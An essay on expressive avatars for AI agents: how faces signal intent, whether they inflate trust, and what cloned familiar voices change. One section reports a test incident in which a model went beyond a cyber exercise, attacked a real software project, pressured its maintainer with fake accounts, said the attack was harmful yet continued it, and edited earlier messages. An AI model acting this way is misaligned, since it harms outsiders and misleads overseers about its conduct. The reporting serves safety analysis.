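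Film animators have long experience of making intentions visible. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), one of whom worked at Pixar, applied two of their techniques to robots. A robot could show forethought by seeming to consider a task before starting it, and it could react afterwards to success or failure. The team used online videos to test robots with both techniques, only one, or neither, in tasks that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They argue that the techniques help people see what a robot is doing and predict what it will do next. The designers of a video know whether the robot has succeeded, but a working agent has to find out before its avatar can react correctly.

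The value of such signals also depends on the task. *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* (Admoni, Weng and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot's nonverbal behaviour made little difference when people had an easy task, but helped them remember more and finish sooner when they had many steps to memorise or were interrupted. By analogy, an expressive avatar may help little with a simple booking, but more with planning a journey with three changes when the user has to resume after a phone call.

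Leonardo could look at a button because the robot, the button and the person were in the same room. An avatar on a phone could do something similar if its eyes followed the agent's position in the browser, so that a user who had asked for Friday would see it looking at Saturday. The browser would have to be connected directly to the face, which it isn't in the reported design of Muse. The user would also need to see the avatar and the page at the same time, and highlighting the date on the page might work better.

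### Looking thoughtful while the user waits

Designers also have a reason to hide the machine's state. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) studied what a virtual person should do while a language model prepares its reply. Eighteen people, mostly students in India, used a headset to talk with Alex, who played a childhood friend, in a virtual café. They had four conversations with him and had to find out four facts about his life in each. Replies took about two seconds. During that wait, Alex just sat there in one conversation, had a loading symbol turning above his head in another, and said things like "hmm" in a third. In the fourth, he tapped his fingers on the table, or folded his arms and looked around.

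| Average rating (1 to 5) | No signal | Loading symbol | Spoken filler | Gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How alive Alex seemed | 3.67 | 3.39 | 3.44 | 4.22 |
| How humanlike he seemed | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

Alex seemed significantly more alive with the gestures than with the loading symbol or the fillers, and significantly more humanlike than with the symbol. Participants also found the gestures less distracting than the symbol or the fillers. The gestures were not significantly better than doing nothing, so the clearest lesson is that a floating symbol spoils the illusion of being in a café. Arora and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm the experience, and advise designers to "Hide the System, Reveal the Character" during short delays.

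The study measured participants' impressions of Alex and of the wait, but not whether they knew what the system was doing. The loading symbol appeared 0.3 seconds after the user stopped speaking and showed only that a reply was coming. Finger-tapping shows the same thing to users who have learned what it means. A test of transparency would have needed a signal that changed when, for example, the connection to the model failed.

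The advice applies to delays of less than three or four seconds, when there is little for a user to supervise, and not to a two-minute search. One participant said it "felt polite to wait" when Alex looked as if he was thinking. That is pleasant in a café, but a user whose agent is stuck on an error page would be waiting for nothing. If the avatar looks thoughtful both when the agent is working and when it is stuck, the expression is as uninformative as the smile that appears after every task. A designer could keep the gesture for the first few seconds and then switch to a plain statement such as "still searching, two sites left".

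### Four sources of information for an operator

A person deciding whether to let an agent continue can use information besides its avatar's face. Muse, for example, lets users watch its browser and asks for approval before purchases.

| Source | What produces it | What it can reveal | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Software that, in designs like Muse's, works from the agent's speech | Whether the agent is listening or talking, and the tone of its words | The state of the task, unless a designer has connected it |
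| Spoken explanation | The model, in answer to a question or as it works | Purposes and reasons, in terms the user understands | Reasons the model doesn't report, and actions that don't fit its words |
| Action log | Software that records each step | What the agent did and in what order | Why it did it, and which of several hundred steps matters |
| Approval request | Software that holds an action until the user answers | The exact action that the agent proposes | Steps that didn't need approval, and options it rejected |

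A user can quickly learn from an explanation such as "I skipped the early trains because of your meeting at eleven" what they might never work out from a log, and can reply that the meeting is cancelled. But the model can produce an explanation effortlessly, and the same words can go with different conduct. A log is stronger evidence because an agent can't buy a ticket for the 7:40 without taking the steps required. By Dragan's rule, those steps are much more probable if the agent is buying the 7:40 than if it is buying the 9:15, while the statement "I'm getting you a good train" is equally probable in both cases.

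### When a model's answers and actions disagree

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, severely tested several of these sources. In July 2026, the institute gave several models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the safeguards that normally limit what Anthropic's models will do in cybersecurity. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code.

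Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the attack for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They had the model continue the task from each edited summary, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. They also asked the model directly, from the same summaries, whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt a real person.

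The model's answers improved as the researchers added information. After about four additions, most of its answers described the attack as out of bounds and harmful. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

If an operator had paused the task at that point and asked through an avatar, "Would this hurt anyone?", the avatar would probably have said yes with a grave expression. The operator might well have wrongly concluded that the agent wouldn't attack. The answer would help predict an attack only if a model that is about to attack answered differently from one that isn't. This model gave the correct answer and attacked anyway, so its answer was as uninformative as a smile that appears after every task.

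Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between words and conduct when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The researchers suggest that training a model to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, an operator who judges an agent by talking to it sees it in the situation where it behaves best.

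The researchers could also read the models' reasoning, the working text that a model writes before it acts. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that contained an attack also contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5's reasoning often included arguments that the maintainer was a simulated character. One common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every such argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.

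Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think it probably comes from a drive to complete the task, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. Such reasoning may convince a reviewer. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify it. A spoken explanation is shorter than this written reasoning and gives the listener even less to check. Even so, the researchers say they could not have understood the incident without the model's reasoning. An agent's explanation can help an operator find out why something happened, even when it poorly predicts what the agent will do next.

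According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute discovered the attack when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July. Nobody had to interpret what the agent said. The evaluation had been running since 25 July, as Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, and the team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But records of system activity reveal an action only after it has begun, and only if somebody checks them.

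Operators also need a log that an agent can't alter, like the institute's record of network traffic, because a log it can rewrite is no more reliable than its own explanations. Shivam reports that the agent edited its earlier messages after someone publicly pointed out what it was doing.

A human reviewer stopped the malicious code at an approval step, rejecting the proposed change despite the fake accounts. The reviewer could read the change line by line and didn't need to know the agent's motives. The accounts were meant to make the reviewer less careful, and a trusted face beside an approval card could have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. The card protects users from a wrong booking only if they read the date and price before pressing Allow, instead of relying on the avatar.

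Järviniemi and colleagues studied agents in a cybersecurity exercise with the safeguards off, which is very different from booking a train, and they say they have no evidence on how far their results apply elsewhere. Results for newer models were mixed. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. Among OpenAI's models the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that the responses it received were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of the models' improvement came from that. Good behaviour by an agent that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave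 when left to work alone, and an operator who sees only the agent's best behaviour can't correct for this by studying its avatar's expression.

Breazeal's participants taught a robot the names of three buttons, and Arora's asked a virtual friend about his life. Neither group had to decide whether an agent should spend their money. An experimenter could test whether an avatar helps with that decision by giving three groups the same agent, one with a face, one with only a voice and one with only a written record. The experimenter would plant errors in some of the agent's tasks and count how many each group caught before approving the tasks. Some of the errors should be ones the agent doesn't notice, because its avatar would look confident in those cases.

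## Whether a face draws more trust than the agent deserves

Misreading an avatar does no harm until the user acts on the mistake, for instance by approving a ticket for the wrong Friday. Critics fear that a human face makes this more likely. Researchers have mostly tested the idea by asking people how much they trust an agent, but trust ratings don't show whether the trust is deserved. If people rate an agent 5.5 out of 7 with a face and 4.8 in plain text, the agent may deserve the higher rating, or people may have stopped noticing its errors. Researchers can tell which only by recording whether the agent was right each time and what people did.

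### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people check chatbots' answers, cites research in which people who had an AI's help with medical questions checked facts less and did worse. It also warns that under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance, though fewer researchers study it. For example, a user who rejects a good booking may waste the evening looking for another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that covers both errors, under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

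A face could raise trust without improving decisions, as in this invented example. Suppose an agent proposes 100 train tickets, of which 70 are right. Users who see the proposals as text accept 75 per cent of the right ones and 45 per cent of the wrong ones. When an avatar presents the same proposals, the figures rise to 85 and 65 per cent.

| Out of 100 proposals | Text | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 52.5 | 59.5 |
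| Right but rejected (under-reliance) | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Wrong but accepted (over-reliance) | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Wrong and rejected | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| All accepted proposals | 66 | 79 |
| All correct decisions | 69 | 70 |

With the avatar, users accept 79 proposals instead of 66, but correct decisions rise only from 69 to 70, because users accept seven more good proposals and six more bad ones. A user who pressed Allow every time without looking would also make 70 correct decisions. A company that counted only accepted proposals would miss this and might call the avatar a success.

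Accepting a wrong ticket rarely costs the same as rejecting a good one. If the first error costs $60 and the second wastes $10 worth of the user's time, the errors cost $985 in total with text and $1,275 with the face. Users with the avatar would therefore lose $290 more, even though they make one more correct decision.

The effect also depends on how good the agent is. Let p be the share of proposals that are right, H the share of right proposals that users accept, and F the share of wrong ones that they accept:

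correct decisions = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

If H and F stay as they are in the example, the face increases the number of correct decisions only when the agent is right more than about 67 per cent of the time. The face raises correct decisions from 73 to 80 if the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, but lowers them from 65 to 60 if the agent is right half the time. A company could therefore improve its agent, find that users with the avatar now make better decisions than users without it, and credit the face, even though users with the avatar are still worse at spotting errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly argues that people who follow an accurate system in everything may perform well but are only complying with it.

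Psychologists separate willingness to accept from ability to discriminate with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting they are. In the example, d′ falls from 0.80 with text to 0.65 with the face.

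Something close to this happened in a real experiment, though it varied how the AI presented its advice, not how the AI looked. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, and others also saw separate advice for each type of data, an explanation, or both. The share of trials in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest version to 66.9 per cent with the richest, still below the 75 per cent they would have reached by accepting all the advice. The richer versions made people accept advice more often but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Across the whole experiment, the published figures imply that people accepted 72 per cent of the right advice and 61 per cent of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the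 two apart) of only about 0.3.

### Small effects, and trust that outlasts errors

In *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) reviewed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a humanlike figure, and analysed 25 of them statistically. Adding a face explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation in results, which for two groups of equal size is a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Making the figure behave more realistically had a smaller effect than adding it.

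Yee and colleagues also found significantly larger effects on questionnaire and interview answers than on behaviour, such as task performance and memory. Anyone who relies on ratings is therefore likely to overestimate how much a face changes behaviour. The faces in those studies were crude by today's standards, and performing a task well is different from catching an agent's mistakes, so the 2.5 per cent figure may not hold for an agent that proposes purchases through a generated face.

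*Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the agent was more humanlike. De Visser's team called this trust resilience, and found that it was stronger when people were more uncertain. One explanation is that people are more forgiving of humans because they expect humans to make mistakes, whereas they expect a machine to work.

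Resilient trust helps when an error is a fluke. If an agent has booked 40 trains correctly and gets one wrong because the rail company redesigned its site that morning, a user who never uses it again is relying on it too little. But in these experiments the agent was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it were slow to notice. Based on these findings, if a company replaced the model behind an avatar with a worse one, the unchanged face would slow the user's justified loss of trust.

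The experiments also suggest that a face isn't necessary for this effect. When de Visser and colleagues gave the agents humanlike ways of repairing trust, such as an apology, the differences between the agents largely disappeared. An agent that apologises in plain text may therefore keep people's trust about as well as one with an avatar. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, too, a line of text expressing regret worked as well as a regretful face.

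*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) reports a later attempt to repeat the result. In the study, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Participants first guessed alone, then heard the agent's suggestion and rated their trust in it, and then gave a final answer. The agents' reliability fell in stages from 100 per cent to 67.5, 50 and zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence of resilience in any of them. Trust could last longer when an agent's reliability slips only from 95 to 85 per cent, because that decline is much harder to notice than a fall to zero.

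### Realistic faces and the uncanny valley

Newer avatars look much more like people, which could make them either more persuasive or more unsettling. The roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed the uncanny valley in 1970, thought that people warm to a figure as it becomes more humanlike, but feel uneasy once it looks almost human. He thought the warmth returns only when the likeness is nearly perfect. The "valley" is the dip this makes in a graph of warmth against human likeness.

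Researchers still disagree about what causes the unease. Some think it evolved to keep people away from threats, because an unusual-looking body may signal danger. Others blame uncertainty about whether the thing is a person or an object. A third explanation is a mismatch between a figure's features. *Trusting the uncanny valley*, a University of Sheffield blog post, suggests that people predict how humans and machines will move, and that a figure that looks robotic but moves like a person violates the prediction. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues found that people had the weakest sense of being with someone when a figure's looks and behaviour differed widely in realism. If mismatch is the cause, a photorealistic face that nods in a loop could be more disturbing than a cartoon that does the same.

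Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, expected realistic avatars to suffer from this effect. They made four one-minute videos in which a realistic or cartoonish avatar of a man or a woman read the same script about gene therapy for colour blindness. In Germany, 491 people each watched one video, which was not labelled as AI-generated, and rated the speaker's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

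| Average rating (1 to 5) | Cartoonish woman | Realistic woman | Cartoonish man | Realistic man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.44 | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.88 |
| Integrity | 3.50 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 3.83 |
| Benevolence | 3.41 | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.81 |

The realistic avatars scored significantly higher on all three measures. Realism explained 1 to 4 per cent of the variation left after the other factors in the analysis, with the largest effect on benevolence. Most of the gain came from the female avatar. The realistic man seemed no more expert than the cartoonish one, although the difference between the sexes in how realism affected perceived expertise fell just short of significance.

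All four avatars spoke the same words, so the cartoonish man was rated almost half a point higher in expertise than the cartoonish woman because of how the speakers looked or moved. Baake and colleagues had only one video of each kind, so smoother animation or a more attractive face could explain some of the differences. They included no false statements in the script, so they could not test whether viewers would accept more errors from a realistic face.

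In the preparatory interviews, eight people talked through their answers as they filled in the questionnaire. They found it hard to judge an avatar's integrity, which includes qualities such as sincerity and fairness, and when unsure they tended to choose the middle of the scale instead of "don't know". The researchers made the "don't know" button more visible for the main study, but the average of 3.7 for integrity may still include many people who had no real opinion on whether a computer-generated speaker was sincere.

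The experiment does not refute the uncanny valley. Viewers rated the "realistic" avatars only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.07 for the cartoonish ones. As Baake and colleagues acknowledge, both types may be on the slope before the valley, where Mori's idea also predicts that more realism is better. Finding a valley would require testing many more levels of realism, including some that viewers could barely distinguish from film.

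Unease about an avatar would be a poor safeguard against trusting the agent too much, since it comes from the skin or the eyes and is no stronger when the agent is wrong. Some researchers have suggested that this unease is useful because it prompts people to examine what an artificial speaker tells them. If so, better avatars would remove that safeguard. But the unease would probably lead people to reject good tickets as well as bad ones, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

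### Warmth, competence and job titles

A face may affect trust mainly by making an agent seem warm. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much warmth matters by varying it separately from competence. The 115 participants, mostly students, typed questions to a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show one of three levels of warmth and one of three levels of competence. Each of the 58 used the chatbot in all nine combinations and rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

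Moving from the lowest level of competence to the highest raised trust by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth. Warmth raised human likeness by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on it. The other 57 participants met chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. A chatbot that seemed to understand the user's state of mind gained about half a point of trust, while one that seemed to share the user's feelings gained none, although it did seem more human.

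These results are fairly reassuring about people's priorities, since trust ought to depend on an agent's ability. The 0.6 points for warmth are harder to justify, because a friendly tone is no evidence that an answer is correct. The larger figure for competence may also be partly undeserved. Kadambi's team used the same model throughout and changed its instructions, so some of what participants took for competence could have been a confident style. The study didn't use an avatar, but a smiling face is closer to warmth than to competence. If a face has the same effect as warmth did, it would make an agent seem much more human but only slightly more trustworthy.

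A short description can matter more than either. In *The Effects of Expertise, Humanness, and Congruence on Perceived Trust, Warmth, Competence*, an online experiment by Krop, Koch and colleagues (2024), participants imagined their first day as a manager at a toy factory. They had seven and a half minutes to read two documents, which was deliberately too little time, then watched videos of an animated mentor giving advice. The researchers introduced the mentor as an expert or a novice, and as a human or an AI. At the end of every video, the mentor recommended an action with a high risk of failure.

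Among the 68 people in the final analysis, the word "expert" had a large effect on trust and a medium effect on willingness to follow the risky advice. Whether the mentor was supposedly a human or an AI made no significant difference to either. Krop and colleagues had removed another 35 people from the sample after many in one group failed to recognise the mentor's costume as a doctor's, and their measure of willingness was not very consistent from one video to the next. But the advice was equally risky in all versions, so the title "expert" raised trust without the advice being any safer. A company could put "travel expert" under any avatar, or under a chat box with no face.

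*The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots* also illustrates how easily a study can confuse human likeness with charm. In March 2023, American adults watched a one-minute video of a tax adviser, either a real woman or an avatar that introduced itself as a digital worker. They then imagined they had lost $60,000 on the stock market and needed help with their tax return. The analysis covered 781 people. Viewers found the avatar less humanlike and less intelligent, but it had no further effect on trust or willingness to hire in a statistical model that controlled for such impressions. The article concludes that human likeness matters more than trust when people decide whether to hire an AI agent. But its scale for human likeness asked whether the adviser seemed happy, humorous, caring, energetic, lively and authentic, so a real but dull accountant could score badly. The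 result may mean only that people would rather hire someone lively, which doesn't make an adviser better at tax returns.

### What people do with the advice

Experiments that measure actions have found less consistent effects than those that collect opinions. *Trust Formation in AI Delegation* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act for consumers, so it is especially relevant to an agent like Muse. Under the registered plan, *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks* (Deng, Li and Zhang, 2024), some participants would meet a plain agent, and others would meet one that explained itself, one that was humanlike, or one with both features. They would give ratings and also play a trust game with the agent. In the usual version, a player decides how much money to hand to a partner, the money grows, and the partner decides how much to give back. The amount handed over measures trust by how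 much money the player will risk.

In the online experiment, with 900 people, adding humanlike cues to an agent that explained itself lowered trust. In a later laboratory experiment with 57 people, however, participants most trusted the agent that had both humanlike cues and explanations. The laboratory team tracked participants' eyes, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how closely people were paying attention. On this view, people who are concentrating can use both the explanation and the social cues, but the cues distract people who are only half paying attention from the explanation.

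That may be right, but people in a laboratory differ from online participants in other ways too, and the second experiment was much smaller. The online setting is probably closer to how people shop on a phone. The avatars were static images and the explanations were text, so a talking face could have a different effect, perhaps a more distracting one. Neither experiment shows which level of trust was better, because a fall in trust is an improvement if the agent was about to waste the participant's money.

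Participants' actions did not match their opinions in an experiment by de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*. Twenty-one people wore headsets and had three minutes to switch off a device that flashed, vibrated and beeped. Two life-size avatars of the same actor stood in front of them, one a three-dimensional recording and the other a computer-modelled character with the same expressions. The avatars gave conflicting instructions at three points, such as when one told the participant to remove the yellow cable and the other said to remove the red one.

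Participants rated the two avatars about equally for ability, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. Few consistently followed one avatar. In the 19 sessions with usable recordings, people followed whichever instruction they heard first in 65 per cent of the conflicts, and eight of the 19 removed both cables. Their ratings afterwards did not consistently match what they had done. Under time pressure, the order in which the avatars spoke seems to have mattered more than their looks. Whatever face it has, an agent may influence a hurried user in the same way by presenting its preferred fare first.

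The lack of a difference between the avatars is weak evidence, as de Souza Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, twice the average that Yee's figure implies. Both avatars also gave instructions that would have switched off the device, so nobody could over-rely on a wrong one.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared panels of three AI advisers, one presented as humanlike and one ordinary. The humanlike presentation did not significantly affect how accurate people's decisions were or how much they relied on the advice. Participants became more confident after consulting either panel. Their ratings of the two panels differed significantly only on autonomy and usefulness. This is a small example of the pattern in the meta-analysis, where ratings changed more than behaviour.

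Two other teams found little or no effect on trust. *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, by Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, reports that simple humanlike touches did not even make an automated agent seem more human. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), people identified enemies and civilians in a simulated life-or-death task with a robot's advice. They trusted the robot equally whether it was in the room or on a screen. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike one.

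### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers mean different things by "humanlike". Baake compared realistic faces with cartoonish ones, Kadambi changed the tone of typed replies, and Li combined still pictures with explanations. Adding a face changes the agent's apparent warmth, age, sex and ability at once, and people may react to any of these. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) argues that humanlike cues work when they fit what the system can do, the purpose of the conversation and the user's culture. A realistic face can support trust in a capable agent, but it backfires when it suggests more understanding than the agent has, and people may then punish errors severely. This conflicts with the forgiveness that de Visser found. Both could be true if people forgive a humanlike agent for errors a person might make, such as misreading a date, but not for errors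 that reveal it is a machine, such as offering to deliver an order in person.

Trust also depends on the task. Baake and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted realistic agents more for medical tasks and cartoonish ones more for casual conversation. An agent like Muse handles both kinds of task with the same avatar. The user's knowledge probably matters too, though *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports mixed evidence. In some studies experts see less risk than novices, but in high-risk settings they sometimes see more.

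How much people trust an avatar can depend on what they have at stake. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people watched a video of a medical avatar in hospital uniform and imagined being either the patient or a relative. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people trusted the avatar less when they imagined being the patient. The team used video because it could not arrange live conversations for the 156 participants it needed. People who watch someone else's conversation don't have to wait for a reply, repeat a question or decide whether to follow the advice, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what users would do.

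Live conversations are harder to compare fairly. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people trained in psychology played a distressed first-year student. Each had four conversations of five to seven minutes, two with an on-screen virtual human and two with a voice alone. On scales from 0 to 10, the voice alone scored slightly higher for trust (7.5 against 7.05) and conversation quality (7.5 against 7.0), and somewhat higher for how well it dealt with the student's concerns (8.15 against 7.2).

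With ten people, a difference of half a point could easily be chance. The virtual human was a Soul Machines product and the voice was ChatGPT's voice mode, so a more natural voice or a quicker reply, rather than the face, could also explain the scores. The interviews are more informative. One participant liked having a friendly face to talk to, another found its negative expressions distressing, and a third said the voice alone let them imagine someone they trusted. Wen and colleagues report that younger participants tended to welcome the face and older ones felt pressure or stigma. A face that helps half the users and bothers the other half can appear to have no effect on average.

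Sorting the main experiments by what they measured makes the remaining disagreement easier to interpret.

| Measure | Study | What people dealt with | Effect of the more humanlike design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Baake and colleagues | One-minute video | Slightly higher trust |
| Ratings | Wen and colleagues | Live spoken conversation | Slightly lower trust, with only ten people |
| Ratings | Kadambi and colleagues | Typed chat | Slightly higher trust in a warmer chatbot |
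| Ratings and behaviour | Li and colleagues | Still picture and text | With explanations, lower trust online and higher in the laboratory |
| Ratings and behaviour | de Souza Cardoso and colleagues | Recorded avatars in a headset | No detectable difference |
| Calibration | de Visser and colleagues | Advice that became less reliable | Trust fell more slowly |
| Calibration | Hapsari and colleagues | Advice that became less reliable | Little sign of a slower fall |

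Only the two studies at the bottom of the table compared trust with an agent's changing reliability, and their results conflict. The critics' fear has some support, mostly from de Visser, but none of these studies measured how many wrong purchases people approve with and without a talking face. The rating studies don't show this either, because a slightly higher score could go with better or worse decisions. Their effects are small, though, so a face alone is unlikely to make a careful user careless. A less careful user who approves hundreds of purchases a year could still lose money from a small effect.

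Such a user can borrow a precaution from Hapsari's procedure, and it works equally well with any face or none. Participants committed to an answer before they heard the agent's, so anyone could see afterwards whether the agent had changed their minds. Someone buying a train ticket could likewise write down the day, the latest acceptable arrival and the highest acceptable price before the avatar starts to speak, then compare the approval card with the note.

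## What a familiar person's likeness changes

Most of the avatars in the trust experiments were unfamiliar to the people who rated them. A company can also give an agent the face or voice of someone the user already knows, such as a teacher, a friend or a famous actor. The user then brings what they remember about that person to the conversation.

Suppose the agent that books the train to Boston speaks in the voice of Dana, a friend who is good at finding cheap fares. The user recognises the voice within seconds. They may also assume the agent is as good at finding fares as Dana and expect it to behave as she would, for instance by mentioning unasked that a ticket is non-refundable. The user is right that the voice resembles Dana's, but is only guessing that the model shares her skill and habits.

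Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) name these effects in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*. In identity activation, a voice brings back memories of its owner. In trait transfer, listeners attribute some of the owner's qualities to the new character. Person reconstruction would go further, with listeners judging the character much as they judge the owner, across many traits. A user can experience identity activation alone, for example by recognizing Dana's voice but still checking the fare.

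### A professor's likeness in virtual reality

An experiment at Purdue University supports the idea that familiarity raises trust. *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents* (Yang, Guo and Mousas, 2026) compared two AI-driven agents that people met in virtual reality. One looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game development professor whom the participants knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Both agents had the same knowledge of game development. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.

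Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, says that a few distinctive features, such as thick black glasses, a beret or a characteristic hairstyle, did most to make a figure familiar. The team also used voice cloning, in which software imitates a speaker from recordings, and she says that it reproduced many voices quite faithfully. Some of her remarks concern participants who recognised themselves or heard their own voice, so those remarks may describe avatars other than Howard's. If she is right about the features, a designer could make a cartoon recognisable with the right glasses and hair, and might try to do so without asking the person it resembles.

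Purdue Polytechnic says people were "significantly more likely" to trust the familiar agent, but doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference. The same wording could describe a gap of either a third of a point or two points on a seven-point scale. The two agents knew the same things, so participants who rated one as more knowledgeable misjudged at least one of them, perhaps by overrating the agent modeled on Howard or underrating the unfamiliar one.

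Howard's likeness also combined familiarity with expertise, since he works in the field the agents talked about. In Krop's toy-factory experiment, the word "expert" was enough to raise trust in an unfamiliar mentor, so Howard's job may explain part of the Purdue result. An experiment could separate familiarity from expertise by adding the likenesses of an acquaintance who knows nothing about games and a stranger introduced as a professor. If the acquaintance's likeness did no better than an ordinary stranger's, familiarity alone would have contributed little.

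### Cloned voices on unfamiliar characters

Kuch and colleagues gave familiar people's voices to virtual characters that looked nothing like them. In their first study, 17 students in Germany rated their lecturer's personality from memory. They then rated a virtual character twice, once after hearing it speak for about 14 seconds in a clone of the lecturer's voice and once after hearing it speak for as long in a clone of a stranger's. The researchers measured the distance between each student's ratings of the lecturer and of the character. For example, a student who gave the lecturer 6 for likeability and the character 4 produced a distance of 2. If people attribute a familiar person's personality to a character with that person's voice, the distances should be smaller with the lecturer's voice.

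They were smaller for likeability (1.96 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale) and agreeableness (1.28 against 1.74 on a five-point scale), but not significantly smaller for competence or the other four personality traits. The second study involved 65 followers of two social media creators and used the creators' voices, with about 43 seconds of speech. Only extraversion showed a significant difference, which was small (1.02 against 1.19). Likeability, competence and trust showed no significant difference.

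The extraversion result could easily be chance. The second study tested eight outcomes without correcting for their number. If a voice had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. There is a reason to expect extraversion to transfer best, because people judge it partly from how loud and lively a voice is. But a clone that reproduces those qualities would sound extraverted to a stranger as well.

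These results don't contradict Purdue's. A smaller distance means only that someone rated the character and its creator more alike, and they could distrust both. Howard's double also had his face and spoke about his own subject, whereas the German characters recited test sentences or trivia. Several participants in the second study doubted that they could judge a personality from so little.

Familiarity may make a clone less convincing. People remember familiar voices in detail, and participants who recognised the creator often pointed out where the clone differed. In the second study, five comments praised the stranger's voice as natural or pleasant, compared with one for the familiar voice. With either voice, participants complained most often about the character's stiff face. Kuch and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which cloned familiar voices remained persuasive in emotional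 calls despite technical flaws. A phone call has no stiff face to distract the listener, so an agent with a friend's voice might be more persuasive over the phone than on video.

### A real person speaking a chatbot's words

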